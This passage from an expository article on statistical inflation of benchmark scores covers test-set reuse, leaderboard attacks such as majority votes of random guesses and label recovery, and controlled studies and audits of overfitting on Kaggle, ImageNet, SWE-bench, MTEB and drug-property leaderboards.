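|---|---|---|---|---|
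| One, fixed in advance | 1 | 13.6 points | 4.3 points | 1.4 points |
| At most three cases removed | 166,751 | 28.0 points | 8.9 points | 2.8 points |
| Any non-empty subset of 100 cases | about 10³⁰ | 60.4 points | 19.1 points | 6.0 points |

If a maker removes up to three cases and reports 79% on 1,000 queries, the true accuracy is at least about 70%, with 95% confidence. To be sure that the gap between reported and true accuracy is below 5 points, the maker would need about 3,100 test queries when removing at most three cases and about 14,600 when removing any number. The number of queries needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the pool. With a pool of 1,000 cases and 10,000 queries, the upper bound on the gap is almost 19 points when the maker can remove any number of cases.

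The ceiling holds for any search method, because the guarantee covers all the subsets at once, including whichever one the search returns. This is true whether the maker deletes cases from left to right, uses a genetic algorithm or runs a hill climber for a week, even if they look at the test score after every step.

The calculation requires the maker to settle the list before seeing any test labels, by fixing the pool, the similarity measure, the number of neighbours and, if a language model writes the answers, the prompt. A new case that the maker writes after studying the test errors is not on the list. The maker can allow for choices planned in advance by multiplying *N* by the number of alternatives. A thousand alternative settings for each of the 10³⁰ subsets would raise the ceiling only from 6.0 to 6.3 points. The queries also have to come from outside the pool, so the calculation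 does not cover a leave-one-out score like the one Gabel and Godehardt's climbers used.

These figures are upper limits rather than forecasts. The union bound adds up the failure probabilities of 10³⁰ case bases as if they never failed together, but case bases that differ by one case give nearly the same answers and tend to get the same queries right by luck. Hoeffding's inequality also assumes the noisiest situation, an accuracy of 50%. For a test set of 50,000 images and an allowed error of one point, it would guarantee scores within that error for only about 550 models. Mania and colleagues did the exact calculation for models with 75.6% accuracy and got 257,397. Accounting for the similarity of the models raised that number about fourfold.

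Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, found that a simpler ceiling was also too high for their own model-search program. They had estimated the inflation with SE × √(2 ln *k*), a common approximation that always lies above SE × *m*ₖ. The formula gave 1.30 points, but picking models by test score instead of by separate validation data added 0.27. They attribute most of the difference to candidates sharing the same test rows. They still recommend the calculation as a screen, because a lead smaller than the ceiling could be luck.

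### When each try depends on earlier scores

Most developers, like the Cambridge researcher, use each score to shape the next version instead of working from a list. This is *adaptive reuse* of the test set. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe the developer as a rule that takes all earlier systems and their scores and produces the next system. Hoeffding's inequality requires a system chosen independently of the test data, so it no longer applies to that next system.

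One can still count the possible systems, as Mania and colleagues do. A score on *n* queries can take only *n* + 1 values, from none right to all right. If the developer learns about the test set only through scores, each sequence of scores determines the next system. After *k* − 1 scores there are at most (*n* + 1)ᵏ⁻¹ sequences, so there are at most that many possible systems in round *k*, and the union bound can cover all of them.

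With 1,000 queries, the ceiling is 6 points for 30 tries listed in advance and 32 points for 30 adaptive tries. If the developer uses each score only to decide whether to keep or discard a change, as a hill climber does, each score has two possible consequences instead of 1,001, and the ceiling for adaptive tries falls to 11 points.

For fixed tries, *N* equals *k*, so the ceiling grows like √(log(*k*)/*n*). For adaptive tries, *N* is some number raised to the power *k*, so log *N* is proportional to *k* and the ceiling grows like √(*k*/*n*), apart from a factor that depends on log *n*.

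Pruning has an advantage over repeatedly rewriting a prompt because the number of candidates is limited. A pool of 100 cases has only 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, however many the climber tries. Gabel and Godehardt's climbers could score thousands of case bases in one run without raising the ceiling, taken over all subsets, on how far the score can rise.

### A majority vote of random guesses

A ceiling of √(*k*/*n*) would matter little if nobody could get near it. Blum and Hardt show that a very simple procedure does. It needs a competition with yes-or-no questions, a leaderboard that shows the score of each submission, and a participant who never looks at the questions:

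1. The participant submits *k* lists of random yes-or-no answers.
2. The participant keeps every list that scores 50% or better and throws away the rest.
3. For each question, the participant takes the majority answer among the lists kept, and submits the result.

In the experiment, the leaderboard used *n* = 4,000 labels. A random list scores 50% on average, with a standard error of 0.8 points. The better half of the lists, which is kept, averages about 50.6%, so each answer on a kept list has about a 50.6% chance of being right. This edge is small, but it favors the correct answer in every kept list, while the random errors largely cancel out in the vote.

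After 400 random submissions, about 200 lists take part in the vote, and the combined list should score about 57% on the leaderboard. Submitting the best of the 400 lists would give about 52.3%. With 4,000 submissions, the vote should reach about 71%. When the number of submissions *k* is well below *n*, the gain is roughly 0.23 × √(*k*/*n*).

Blum and Hardt kept another 8,000 labels for the final test, and these had not affected any leaderboard score. The combined list got about 50% of them right, as a random list would, so the steady improvement on the leaderboard was all inflation.

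A variant of this method raises the score further. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) describes a participant who reverses every answer on the lists that score below 50%, so that those lists also score above 50% and can be included in the vote. On 1,000 labels, the score rose from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions. The same calculation as before predicts 79%.

The participant could write all the random lists before the competition starts. Only the last submission depends on the scores, as Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) point out in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*. The union bound covers the random lists, none of which scores far from 50%, but it doesn't cover the vote, which is one of up to 2ᵏ votes the participant could have formed. The climber in the pruning example did much the same when it tested 20 deletions and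 combined the ten that had helped.

This worst case raises the amount of test data a developer needs. To keep the error under 5 points with 95% confidence, about 2,100 queries are enough for 1,000 tries fixed in advance, and about 3,500 for a million. Against the majority vote, 1,000 tries would need about 20,000 queries, and a million would need about 20 million. Blum and Hardt's Ladder and the method in Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) reduce the number of queries needed by limiting how much a developer can learn from each score.

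Given enough submissions, a participant can recover every label exactly. They submit a list of yes-or-no answers, then change one answer and submit again. The score rises if the new answer is right and falls if it is wrong. Repeating this for each of the *n* questions reveals the whole answer key after *n* + 1 submissions, and the next list scores 100%.

Feldman and colleagues cite results showing that faster methods can recover all the labels from about *n*/log *n* accuracy scores. Scores that carry more detail than accuracy reveal the labels faster still. In *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, Whitehill (2017) deduced the labels in small batches from log-loss, a score that depends on how much probability a submission gives to the correct answer. In the first stage of a cancer-screening competition, Whitehill got a perfect score and ranked fourth of 848 without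 training a classifier for the task.

A developer honestly trying to improve a system would not do this by accident. Developers more often select and combine whatever scored well, and the number of possible answers then affects how quickly the score can rise. Feldman and colleagues proved that someone who starts with no knowledge of the labels needs at least on the order of *m* times as many submissions to overfit by a given amount with *m* classes as with two. This holds until the number of submissions becomes very large. A random guess among 1,000 classes is rarely right, so you learn little from its score about any one label.

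Prior knowledge makes a test set with many classes easier to attack. Feldman and colleagues attacked ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 50,000 test images, starting from a model with about 75% accuracy. Their best attack considered only the images on which the model was least confident and chose between its top two guesses for each, which made the task almost binary. After 5,000 submissions, the attack inflated the score by about 3 points.

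## How much inflation do controlled experiments find?

In controlled experiments on test-tuning, researchers search for the best version of a system on one set of queries, then check the winner on queries the search never used. The inflation varies widely. Picking the best of 30 random settings for a neural network raised its average score by 0.1 to 2.8 points without making the network any better. Hill climbing over subsets, with a few hundred queries or fewer, has added more than ten points.

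### Thirty random settings on five datasets

Fregonara and colleagues, who found test-tuning in the BERT and PyTorch code, also measured how it affects scores. They trained 36,000 models on five classification datasets. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and MNIST-1D contains short signals based on handwritten digits. The other three are GLUE tasks: RTE asks whether one sentence follows from another, MRPC whether two sentences mean the same, and CoLA whether a sentence is grammatical.

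On each dataset they used eight neural networks and tuned their *hyperparameters*, the settings that a developer fixes before training. One of these is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network. They also tuned the random seed that determines the network's starting weights. For each network, they repeated this procedure 30 times:

1. Draw a training set at random from all the examples, with replacement. Split the examples that were never drawn, about 37% of the total, into two equal halves, a tuning set and a test set.
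2. Pick 30 random combinations of settings and train one model with each.
3. Score all 30 models on both the tuning set and the test set.
4. Note which model did best on the tuning set and which did best on the test set.

They then computed the gap between the two ways of choosing:

gap = (test score of the model that did best on the test set) − (test score of the model that did best on the tuning set)

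The gap can't be negative, because the first term is the highest of the 30 test scores. It was zero in 41% of the runs on MNIST-1D, 48% on CIFAR-10 and 13% on MRPC, nearly always because the same model scored highest on both sets.

The tuning set and the test set are random halves of the same leftover examples, so the winners chosen on each are equally good on average. The tuning-set winner's test score is unbiased because the test set played no part in choosing it. Averaged over many runs, the gap between the two winners' test scores therefore equals the inflation. Fregonara and colleagues checked whether the winners for CIFAR-10 were equally good by scoring them on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected set of 2,000 similar images. The winners chosen on the tuning set averaged 86.16% and those chosen on the test set averaged 86.12%, so tuning on the test set brought no real improvement.

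The last column of the table gives the inflation that the expected-maximum rule predicts for 30 versions that all have the average accuracy of the eight networks and whose scores vary independently by chance.

| Dataset | Test queries | Gap for each network (points) | Average gap | Rule for 30 equal, unrelated versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.20 to 0.85 | 0.62 | 1.8 |
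| MRPC | 750 | 0.99 to 1.58 | 1.28 | 2.7 |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 0.72 to 1.56 | 1.13 | 3.7 |
| RTE | 509 | 1.26 to 2.81 | 1.80 | 4.2 |

The measured gaps are between a quarter and a half of what the rule predicts. Some of the random settings must have been bad (the learning rates on MNIST-1D ranged over a factor of 1,000), so fewer than 30 models had a real chance of scoring highest. Models trained on the same examples also tend to miss the same queries.

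Fregonara and colleagues call the inflation mild. They compare it with run-to-run noise, the standard deviation of a properly tuned network's test score over the 30 runs. The average gap was smaller than this noise for 35 of the 40 combinations of network and dataset, and about half the noise on the two image datasets. The highest ratio of gap to noise was 1.25, for DistilBERT (a small relative of BERT) on RTE.

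Comparing the gap with the noise makes the gap look more harmless than it is, because averaging several runs reduces noise but not inflation. For one of the larger networks on MNIST-1D, the noise was 1.76 points and the gap was 0.97. Averaging 30 runs cuts the noise to about 0.3 points and leaves the gap unchanged.

Tuning on the test set inflated scores far less than training on it. Picking among 30 normally trained models by test score raised the score by at most 9.6% of the gap between the properly tuned score and the score of models trained on the test data.

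### Rankings when every team test-tunes

A benchmark with inflated scores can still be useful if it ranks better systems higher. To check whether it does, Fregonara and colleagues ranked the eight networks on each dataset by their average scores over the 30 runs.

Fregonara and colleagues first tuned one network at a time on the test set and left its seven rivals properly tuned. This let 18 of the 40 networks overtake at least one rival. On RTE, BERT came fifth with 67.85% when properly tuned. Test-tuning raised its score to 69.60% and moved it past the two networks directly above it, which had 68.53% and 68.35%. They cite a July 2026 audit of leaderboards for predicting how drugs behave in the body, in which a single deliberately test-tuned model reached the top ranks.

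When all eight networks were test-tuned on the five datasets, a network overtook a rival in only 2 of 40 cases. Both times the two networks were nearly level beforehand, 0.30 points apart on MRPC and 0.14 on CoLA. The best network on each dataset stayed the same. The order changed little because test-tuning raised all the scores by similar amounts.

Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test set does fairly little harm to rankings when all the compared models are tuned this way. They argue that researchers who tune properly have trouble publishing because they must beat older, test-tuned results. They consider the comparison reasonable if these researchers also tune on the test set and say so, but they don't want the practice to become normal.

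Their own figures weaken the case somewhat. As they acknowledge, CIFAR-10 provides little evidence, because its eight networks perform too differently for tuning to change their order much, even in the unfair comparison. The count of 2 in 40 also depends on averaging 30 runs, which few published results do. In a single run, tuning all eight networks on the test set reversed the order of 1.0 to 3.6 of their 28 pairs on average, depending on the dataset. That is still fewer than the 2.5 to 7.2 pairs that differed between two properly tuned runs, so run-to-run variation is a bigger problem than test-tuning for anyone who relies on a ranking from a single run.

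Every network also got exactly 30 tries. Real teams don't agree on a limit, so if everyone tunes on the test set, the teams that can run the most tries could rank higher on a leaderboard.

For case bases, the main limit of Fregonara and colleagues' experiments is that they used random search, which draws each combination of settings without regard to earlier scores. They say that methods which learn from earlier scores, including manual tuning, could produce larger gaps, and that they chose random search because the test-tuning they had found in published work was of that kind. A hill climber uses earlier scores at every step. Deleting a case can also fix one particular query while leaving the rest alone, which a new learning rate is unlikely to do because it affects the whole network.

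### Hill climbing over subsets of features

In the 1990s and 2000s, researchers studying *feature selection* measured how much hill climbing inflates the score. A feature is a fact that describes a case, such as temperature or pulse, and feature selection picks which features the system may use. If the case base is a table with one row per case, feature selection deletes columns and pruning deletes rows. Both search for the subset with the best score.

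The usual method in this work was the *wrapper*, which tests a set of features by running the learning program on them and estimating its accuracy, often by cross-validation within the training data. Forward selection starts with no features and keeps adding whichever one raises the estimate most. Backward elimination starts with all the features and removes one at a time. Kohavi and Sommerfield (1995), in *Feature Subset Selection Using the Wrapper Method*, describe both as simple hill climbing.

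Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, ran forward selection on data with completely random features and labels. No program can do better than guessing on such data, so any apparent skill is inflation. With 100 training examples, the estimate for the best subset was 26% too optimistic. They mention that a few machine-learning researchers had recently published the estimates that guided their search as final results.

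The problem was smaller on real data with more examples. Kohavi and John report 70 searches by Kohavi and Sommerfield on datasets with more than 250 examples. The estimate was too high by more than two standard deviations in ten of them and too low by that much in one. Chance alone would produce about 3.5 such errors, split evenly between the two directions, so errors on the high side were nearly six times as common as expected. Kohavi and John concluded that overfitting is mainly a problem with small datasets, and that a search may still find the right subset because relative accuracy matters most. Fregonara and colleagues made much the same argument 29 years later.

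The argument fails if the search inflates some of the options more than others. Reunanen (2004), in *A Pitfall in Determining the Optimal Feature Subset Size*, showed that this happens when deciding whether to remove any features at all. For waveform, one of the study's ten datasets, Reunanen ran forward selection on 1,000 examples, using the leave-one-out accuracy of a one-nearest-neighbour classifier to choose features. That accuracy rose from about 74% with all 40 features to over 79% with the best 12. On 4,000 examples not used in the search, the 12 features were 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the full set.

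The comparison is lopsided, like one between a full case base and the best of many pruned ones, because there is only one full feature set but about 138 billion ways to choose 20 of the 40 features.

Reunanen repeated the waveform experiment with fewer examples, running each version ten times. With about 60 examples for the search, the best subset seemed to beat the full set by 22 points on average. The apparent gain was 15 points with 125 examples, 12 with 250, 8 with 500 and 5 with 1,000. On fresh queries, the best subset was on average within three points of the full set at every size.

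Most of the other datasets gave similar results for the nearest-neighbour program. On sonar, with 60 features and 105 examples for the search, the apparent gain was 13 points, but the average change on fresh queries was within two points of zero. The clear exception was a dataset of spam emails, with an apparent gain of 18 points and a real gain of 14. Most of the real gain came from one feature that the program had been weighting too heavily because its values had a much wider range than the others. The result changed markedly once Reunanen put all the features on the same scale.

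Feature selection did improve some of the neural networks. On the 1,000 waveform examples, the network appeared to gain 16 points and actually gained 10. So a large apparent gain can be almost all inflation with one learning program and mostly real with another, and the score that guided the search doesn't distinguish the two cases.

### Searching harder

Reunanen also tried a more thorough search, which goes back after each addition and checks whether removing an earlier feature now helps. With the nearest-neighbour program, its apparent gains were one to three points higher than those of plain forward selection on all four datasets with results for both. On fresh queries, both methods averaged within two points of no change. The differences between the two searches are small compared with the variation between runs, but they are what one would expect if the extra searching mostly found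 subsets that scored well by luck.

Reunanen (2003), in *Overfitting in Making Comparisons Between Variable Selection Methods*, examined published claims that more exhaustive search methods were better than simple ones. Those claims were based on the scores that had guided the searches, and some of them did not hold up on independent test sets.

Cunningham and Loughrey (2005), in *Overfitting in Wrapper-Based Feature Subset Selection*, argue that the more feature subsets a search visits, the more likely it is to find one that scores well on the training data and badly on new data. They modified a genetic algorithm to stop before overfitting sets in, and the subsets it found then generalized better. Loughrey and Cunningham (2005), in *Using Early-Stopping to Avoid Overfitting in Wrapper-Based Feature Selection Employing Stochastic Search*, extended early stopping to simulated annealing, a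 search that sometimes accepts a worse subset to escape a local optimum.

### When tuning leaves a worse system

Besides inflating the score, a search that goes on too long can replace a better system with a worse one, as deleting case 4 did in the constructed example. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) call this *overtuning* and measure it in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*.

At any point in a search, the maker holds the version with the best tuning score so far. Overtuning is that version's true error minus the lowest true error of any version held so far. It is zero if the search has never replaced a better version with a worse one. Schneider and colleagues divide overtuning by the search's largest improvement in true error over the first version. A result of 0.1 means that the search lost a tenth of its best gain, and a result above 1 means that the maker ended up with a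 version worse than the first.

They applied this to seven published collections of tuning runs, all of which had used random search or a fixed grid of settings, and estimated true error on separate test sets. They left out runs in which tuning had gained almost nothing. About 60% of the remaining runs had no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of their best gain. In about 10%, the final version was worse than the first. One collection showed almost no overtuning, but in two others more than half of the runs had some and over 15% ended worse than they began.

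One of the collections varied the conditions systematically, in 14,400 runs with 500 random settings each. Schneider and colleagues used it to estimate the inflation of the tuning score, meaning how far the winner's tuning score fell short of its test error. For a simple linear model trained on 500 examples, with a fifth of them set aside for tuning and accuracy as the measure, the estimate is about 3.0 points. Using 5,000 examples instead of 500 lowers it by 2.6 points. Replacing the single split with five-fold cross-validation lowers it by 2.0 points, or by 2.8 if the cross-validation is repeated five times. These are average effects from a statistical model that adds them together, so they need not hold for every combination. The researchers also retrained each winner on all the examples before testing it, which improves the test result and makes the inflation look smaller than it was.

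In the same analysis, the inflation was 2.1 points higher for CatBoost, a program that combines many decision trees, than for the linear model. Test-tuning both on a small dataset would give CatBoost an undeserved two-point lead, which is another reason to be careful with rankings. Fregonara and colleagues' experiment couldn't show this because the networks it compared on any one dataset were all of the same broad type. Cawley and Talbot had warned that the effects of overfitting a tuning score are often as large as the differences between learning programs (*On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, 2010).

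### What decides the size

The number of test queries has the clearest effect. Fregonara and colleagues also picked winners among the same trained CIFAR-10 models by their score on the 2,000 images of CIFAR-10.1. This inflated the score by about 0.4 points, compared with 0.12 points on the 11,040 test images. The standard error on the smaller set is about 3.4 times as large, which accounts for the difference almost exactly. Reunanen's waveform results also fit. With sixteen times as many examples, the gain from luck should fall to a quarter, and the apparent gain fell from 22 points to 5.

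More tries increase the inflation, but most of the increase comes early. On four of the five datasets, tuning on the test set reliably beat proper tuning after three random settings. On the fifth, CIFAR-10, it took about 15. Schneider and colleagues found that the chance of overtuning rises with the length of the search and then levels off.

For the score to be inflated, the tries also have to differ from each other without being plainly worse. Reunanen's data include a tic-tac-toe dataset with nine features. With 479 examples, the nearest-neighbour search kept all nine, and the apparent gain was zero. Leaving out any part of the board presumably did more harm than luck could make up for.

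The evidence on feedback is more mixed. Schneider and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn, which compared random search with *Bayesian optimization* on 64 datasets. Bayesian optimization uses the scores so far to predict which settings are promising and tries those next. It produced more inflation than random search, but its winners also did slightly better on fresh data. Larger tuning sets reduced the inflation from picking the winner, but the inflation from the search adapting to earlier scores could persist. An older study of 17 datasets by Fabris and Freitas found no significant link between the number of tries and the inflation.

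In Schneider and colleagues' comparison, two Bayesian methods overtuned slightly more often than random search but lost less performance when they did. So when tuning only a few hyperparameters, using earlier scores to choose the next configuration seems to do little harm and may be worthwhile.

Searching through feature subsets seems to inflate the score more than trying random settings. RTE had 509 test queries, and the best of 30 random settings was inflated by 1.8 points on average. The waveform search with 500 examples had a similar number of queries and a similar accuracy, but its apparent gain was 8 points with almost no real change. Forward selection through 40 features scores 820 subsets, but by the expected-maximum rule, going from 30 versions to 820 should raise the inflation by only about half, to less than 3 points. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from feedback,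 since forward selection can keep one lucky feature and then look for another to add to it. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different data and learning programs.

None of these experiments pruned a case base on the test set. Pruning by hill climbing is much more like the feature searches than like random search over learning rates, because both add or remove one item at a time and keep the changes that raise the score. Hill climbing through a pool of 100 cases on a few hundred test queries therefore probably inflates the score by several points, and could easily inflate it by more than ten.

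## Have public benchmarks been overfitted by repeated use?

Large public benchmarks have mostly shown little overfitting despite years of reuse. In Kaggle competitions with tens of thousands of test questions, people who tuned on the public score typically scored at most about a point lower on questions that had given them no feedback. Overfitting has been worse on small benchmarks where the top scores are close. The top score on a 50-task language-model benchmark may be three or four points too high, and a drug model tuned on the test set can move from tenth place to first.

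### Kaggle's two leaderboards

Kaggle splits each test set at random into a public part and a private part. Participants receive all the questions without the answers and don't know which part each question belongs to. During the competition, they see only their score on the public part. After the deadline, Kaggle publishes the private scores, which decide the winner. Thousands of people therefore tune on the public part, while the private part serves as held-out data.

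*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each and found little overfitting. In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap between the two scores was mostly within 2 points and was negative about as often as positive.

That average is a weak test because it covers every submission, including failed ideas, which score too low by luck about as often as too high. Only the versions that people keep are inflated. Roelofs and colleagues therefore also looked at the top tenth of submissions by public score. Among the four accuracy competitions with the most submissions, two showed almost no gap between public and private scores even in this group. In a speech-recognition competition, the private scores were higher than the public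 ones. In a competition to predict insurance purchases, the public scores were about a point too high.

The insurance competition had 59,657 public test questions and 24,532 submissions. On a yes-or-no test of that size, one participant could gain about 14 points by using that many submissions to build a majority vote of random guesses, whereas the competitors who were trying to win gained about one point.

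As a third check, the researchers calculated how likely a random split would be to produce each submission's gap. The top tenth of submissions had the least likely gaps, and each team's first entry had the most ordinary ones. Mild overfitting would produce that order. But with nearly 200,000 test questions, even a tiny gap is unlikely to be chance, and many submissions probably came from the same standard programs, so chance would have affected their gaps in similar ways.

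Five of the 34 accuracy competitions had larger gaps, and Roelofs and colleagues set them aside as outliers, partly because in several the gap shrank among the very best submissions. In one, the public and private parts contained different kinds of data. Another had a public set of 90 questions, and two had private sets of 100 and 209. The last had about 4,000 brain recordings, but they came from only seven people. Anyone with a few hundred test queries is in a similar position to these outliers. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for protection against overfitting by reuse.

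### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet have no private half, so Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for them in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), following the original collection procedures as closely as they could. The accuracy of existing models fell by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet images.

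The pattern across models doesn't fit severe overfitting, despite the large drops. If researchers had fitted the old test images over the years, newer models would have improved on the old set and stalled on the new one. Instead, the models ranked in nearly the same order on both sets, and each point gained on the old set came with more than a point gained on the new one. The drops are also far too large for selection to explain. With 50,000 images and 75% accuracy, the standard error is 0.19 points, so choosing the best of 1,000 equally accurate models with independent errors would inflate the score by only about 0.6 points.

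Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, although they had tried to prevent this by matching the old and new images on how often crowd workers agreed that a picture fitted its label. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a flaw in the matching. Only a few workers judged each picture, so the measured agreement was noisy, and the pool of new candidates contained more poor pictures than the old set did. A new picture with high measured agreement was therefore more likely than an old one to owe it to lucky judgments. The score of the best of 30 versions is inflated in the same way. After correcting for the bias in matching, Engstrom and colleagues could not account for 3.6 points, give or take 1.5, of an 11.7-point drop on ImageNet.

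Those 3.6 points could include some overfitting, but they could also come from other differences between the two sets of images. We can't distinguish these causes using a test set collected years later. Kaggle's random splits mostly rule out such differences, so the Kaggle comparison is better evidence about reuse.

### The explanations from 2019

In the same year, two groups offered explanations for why repeated use of benchmarks had not caused the expected overfitting. Mania and colleagues pointed to the similarity of ImageNet models, and Feldman and colleagues pointed to the large number of classes.

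Having many classes can't be the whole explanation, because 40 of the 120 Kaggle competitions used AUC, a measure designed for yes-or-no tasks, and gave similar results. Roelofs and colleagues could not calculate error bars for those 40, however. A simpler and perhaps more important reason is that most participants submit sensible models trained on plenty of data, and improving such a model a little is easier than overfitting a test set of 50,000 questions through one score at a time. Kaggle also limits how many entries a team can submit per day.

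Roelofs and colleagues went further and questioned whether limiting test set reuse makes results more reliable at all. They thought differences between test data and real data might be the more pressing problem. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2019, but the evidence came only from image classifiers and Kaggle competitions, much of it from one overlapping group of researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. The public leaderboards for language models that followed often have only a few hundred questions.

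### Correcting the top of a language-model leaderboard

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a system can fix 500 real software problems. In November 2026 Xu and colleagues examined its leaderboard as it stood on 27 February 2026, when two systems tied for first place at 79.2%. The estimate that this score was 0.9 points too high comes from replaying the contest on random samples of its own tasks:

1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, with replacement.
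2. Score all 173 systems on this sample and find the winner.
3. Subtract the winner's score on all 500 tasks from its score on the sample. The difference is usually positive, because the sample's winner was partly lucky in that sample.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times, average the differences, and multiply by √(268/500), because a score on 500 tasks is less noisy than a score on 268.

Each sample has fewer than 500 tasks because small gaps between the real scores are partly luck, and with full-sized samples the procedure would count too much of that luck as real differences. Smaller samples are noisier, so nearly equal systems swap ranks, as they would on a new set of tasks.

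The same samples show how secure each rank is. The two leaders won 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-place system won 26.4%. Xu and colleagues gave each system the range of ranks that covers at least 80% of its draws, then put systems whose ranges share a common rank into one tier. The leading tier contained 13 of the 173 systems, or 29 when the ranges covered 99% of the draws.

To check the method, they split the tasks of 14 benchmarks in half 200 times, picked the leader on one half and scored it again on the other. The leader's score fell by 2.38 points on average. After the correction, the average error was 0.73 points. The 2.38-point fall is the most direct evidence in the paper because it doesn't depend on the correction being right. It probably overstates the inflation on the full benchmarks, since halving the tasks raises inflation by a factor of about 1.4.

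| Benchmark | Tasks | Systems | Top score | Corrected | Systems in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| Tau2 Retail | 114 | 7 | 84.2% | 82.0% | 5 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |

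The correction for SWE-bench Verified is 0.90 points, but a separate robustness check in the paper gives 1.12, so the correction is best stated as about one point. That is still large compared with announced advances. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

This correction covers only the luck involved in picking the highest of the listed scores. That luck inflates the top score even when the questions are secret and every team submits once, so the winning score on Kaggle's private leaderboard is also a little too high. If a team tried 50 versions on the 500 tasks and submitted the best one, the 0.9 points don't include the extra inflation. Xu and colleagues list this selective reporting among the biases their method leaves out.

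### Choosing the prompt on an embedding benchmark

Many systems that search text use an *embedding model*, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Some of these models accept a short instruction, or prompt, that describes the task. MTEB, a widely used collection of embedding benchmarks, scores each model with one prompt per task, which the model's developer can choose.

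In *One prompt is not enough* (May 2026), Kostiuk and Enevoldsen tested how much the choice of prompt affects an embedding model's score. They used language models to write about 40 reasonable prompts for each of 11 tasks and ran six embedding models with every prompt. The variation between prompts was typically 2% to 6% of the score, but it reached 30% to 45% for some combinations of model and task.

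They then ranked the six models by adding up their placings over the 11 tasks. With the default prompts, bge-large came fifth. It rose to third when it got its best prompt on each task and its rivals kept their defaults. By giving one model its best prompts and the others their worst, the researchers could put any of the six in first place, including the one that had been last. This requires one party to set every model's prompts, which could happen when a company compares its own product with others, but not on a leaderboard where each developer sets only their own prompt.

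It is unclear how much of bge-large's rise is inflation. Some of its default prompts were plainly poor, so a better prompt may also help on new queries. The rest of the rise is luck, because Kostiuk and Enevoldsen picked the best of about 40 prompts by the same scores they then used for the ranking. For most models, the published MTEB score was higher than the median score over the new prompts. This may be because developers picked favourable prompts, or because a model does best with the instruction it was trained on.

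The choice of prompt matters for case bases because the embedding model often determines which cases a system retrieves. Changing its prompt changes the neighbours of many queries at once.

### Test-tuning on drug-property leaderboards

The Therapeutics Data Commons (TDC) runs 22 leaderboards for predicting a drug's absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity (ADMET). According to TDC's *Leaderboard Guidelines*, developers download the test set along with the training data, calculate their own scores and submit them through a form. They can therefore score as many versions as they like before submitting one.

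In *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting*, which Fregonara and colleagues cite, Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues (2026) checked the ten models that held the top three places on these leaderboards. They could not run four of them from the public code and instructions. A fifth, MiniMol, had been trained on molecules that were also in the test sets. Its makers had tried to remove test molecules from the training data by comparing written formulas, but the same drug can have more than one formula. Danazol stayed in because one formula specified its three-dimensional shape and the other did not.

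Two more models had been tuned on test data, apparently by accident. Their developer called a function that reshuffled the whole dataset before tuning, so some test molecules were used to choose the settings. When Koleiev and colleagues repaired the split, one model fell from first place to third and the other from second to eighth. Only three of the ten models passed every check.

For each of the 22 leaderboards, the audit team also tuned two models of its own, one properly, by cross-validation on the training data, and the other on the public test set. In both cases it chose groups of molecular features by forward selection, then searched over the learning program's settings. The properly tuned models reached the top three on two leaderboards, while the models tuned on the test set did so on ten and came first on five.

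| Property to predict | Score, properly tuned | Rank | Score, test-tuned | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the liver enzyme CYP2D6 breaks the drug down | 0.684 | 10 | 0.757 | 1 |
| Whether the drug enters the brain | 0.923 | 2 | 0.938 | 1 |
| How easily the drug crosses a layer of gut cells (average error, lower is better) | 0.288 | 7 | 0.269 | 2 |
| How widely the drug spreads through the body | 0.495 | 11 | 0.491 | 13 |

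In the last row, the test-tuned model did worse than the properly tuned one even on the test set, so this kind of search doesn't always find the subset that scores best. Elsewhere, Koleiev and colleagues describe larger jumps, such as from eighth place to first for drugs that enter the brain, but these start from an untuned model. In the brain example, the properly tuned model was already second.

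The experiment has weaknesses. Koleiev and colleagues mostly work for a company that develops such models, and they present their own as an example of good practice. Their "proper" rank is the best test rank of three versions, so it also involved a little test-tuning, which if anything makes the reported contrast too small. Both sets of scores come from the public test data, so they show how much test-tuning improves leaderboard results, but not how the two kinds of model would do on new molecules.

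Leaderboard ranks are easy to climb partly because they are unstable. In *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET*, Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt (2026) compared 11 prediction methods on the same 22 datasets, which range from 475 to 13,094 molecules. They averaged 250 scores per method and dataset, using ten ways of dividing the molecules, five folds and five random starts. When they used only one held-out fold and one random start, the method with the best average rank matched the winner from the full average only 37.2% of the time. A TDC leaderboard uses a single fixed split. With a fifth of its molecules in the test set, the smallest of these datasets would have about 95 test queries.

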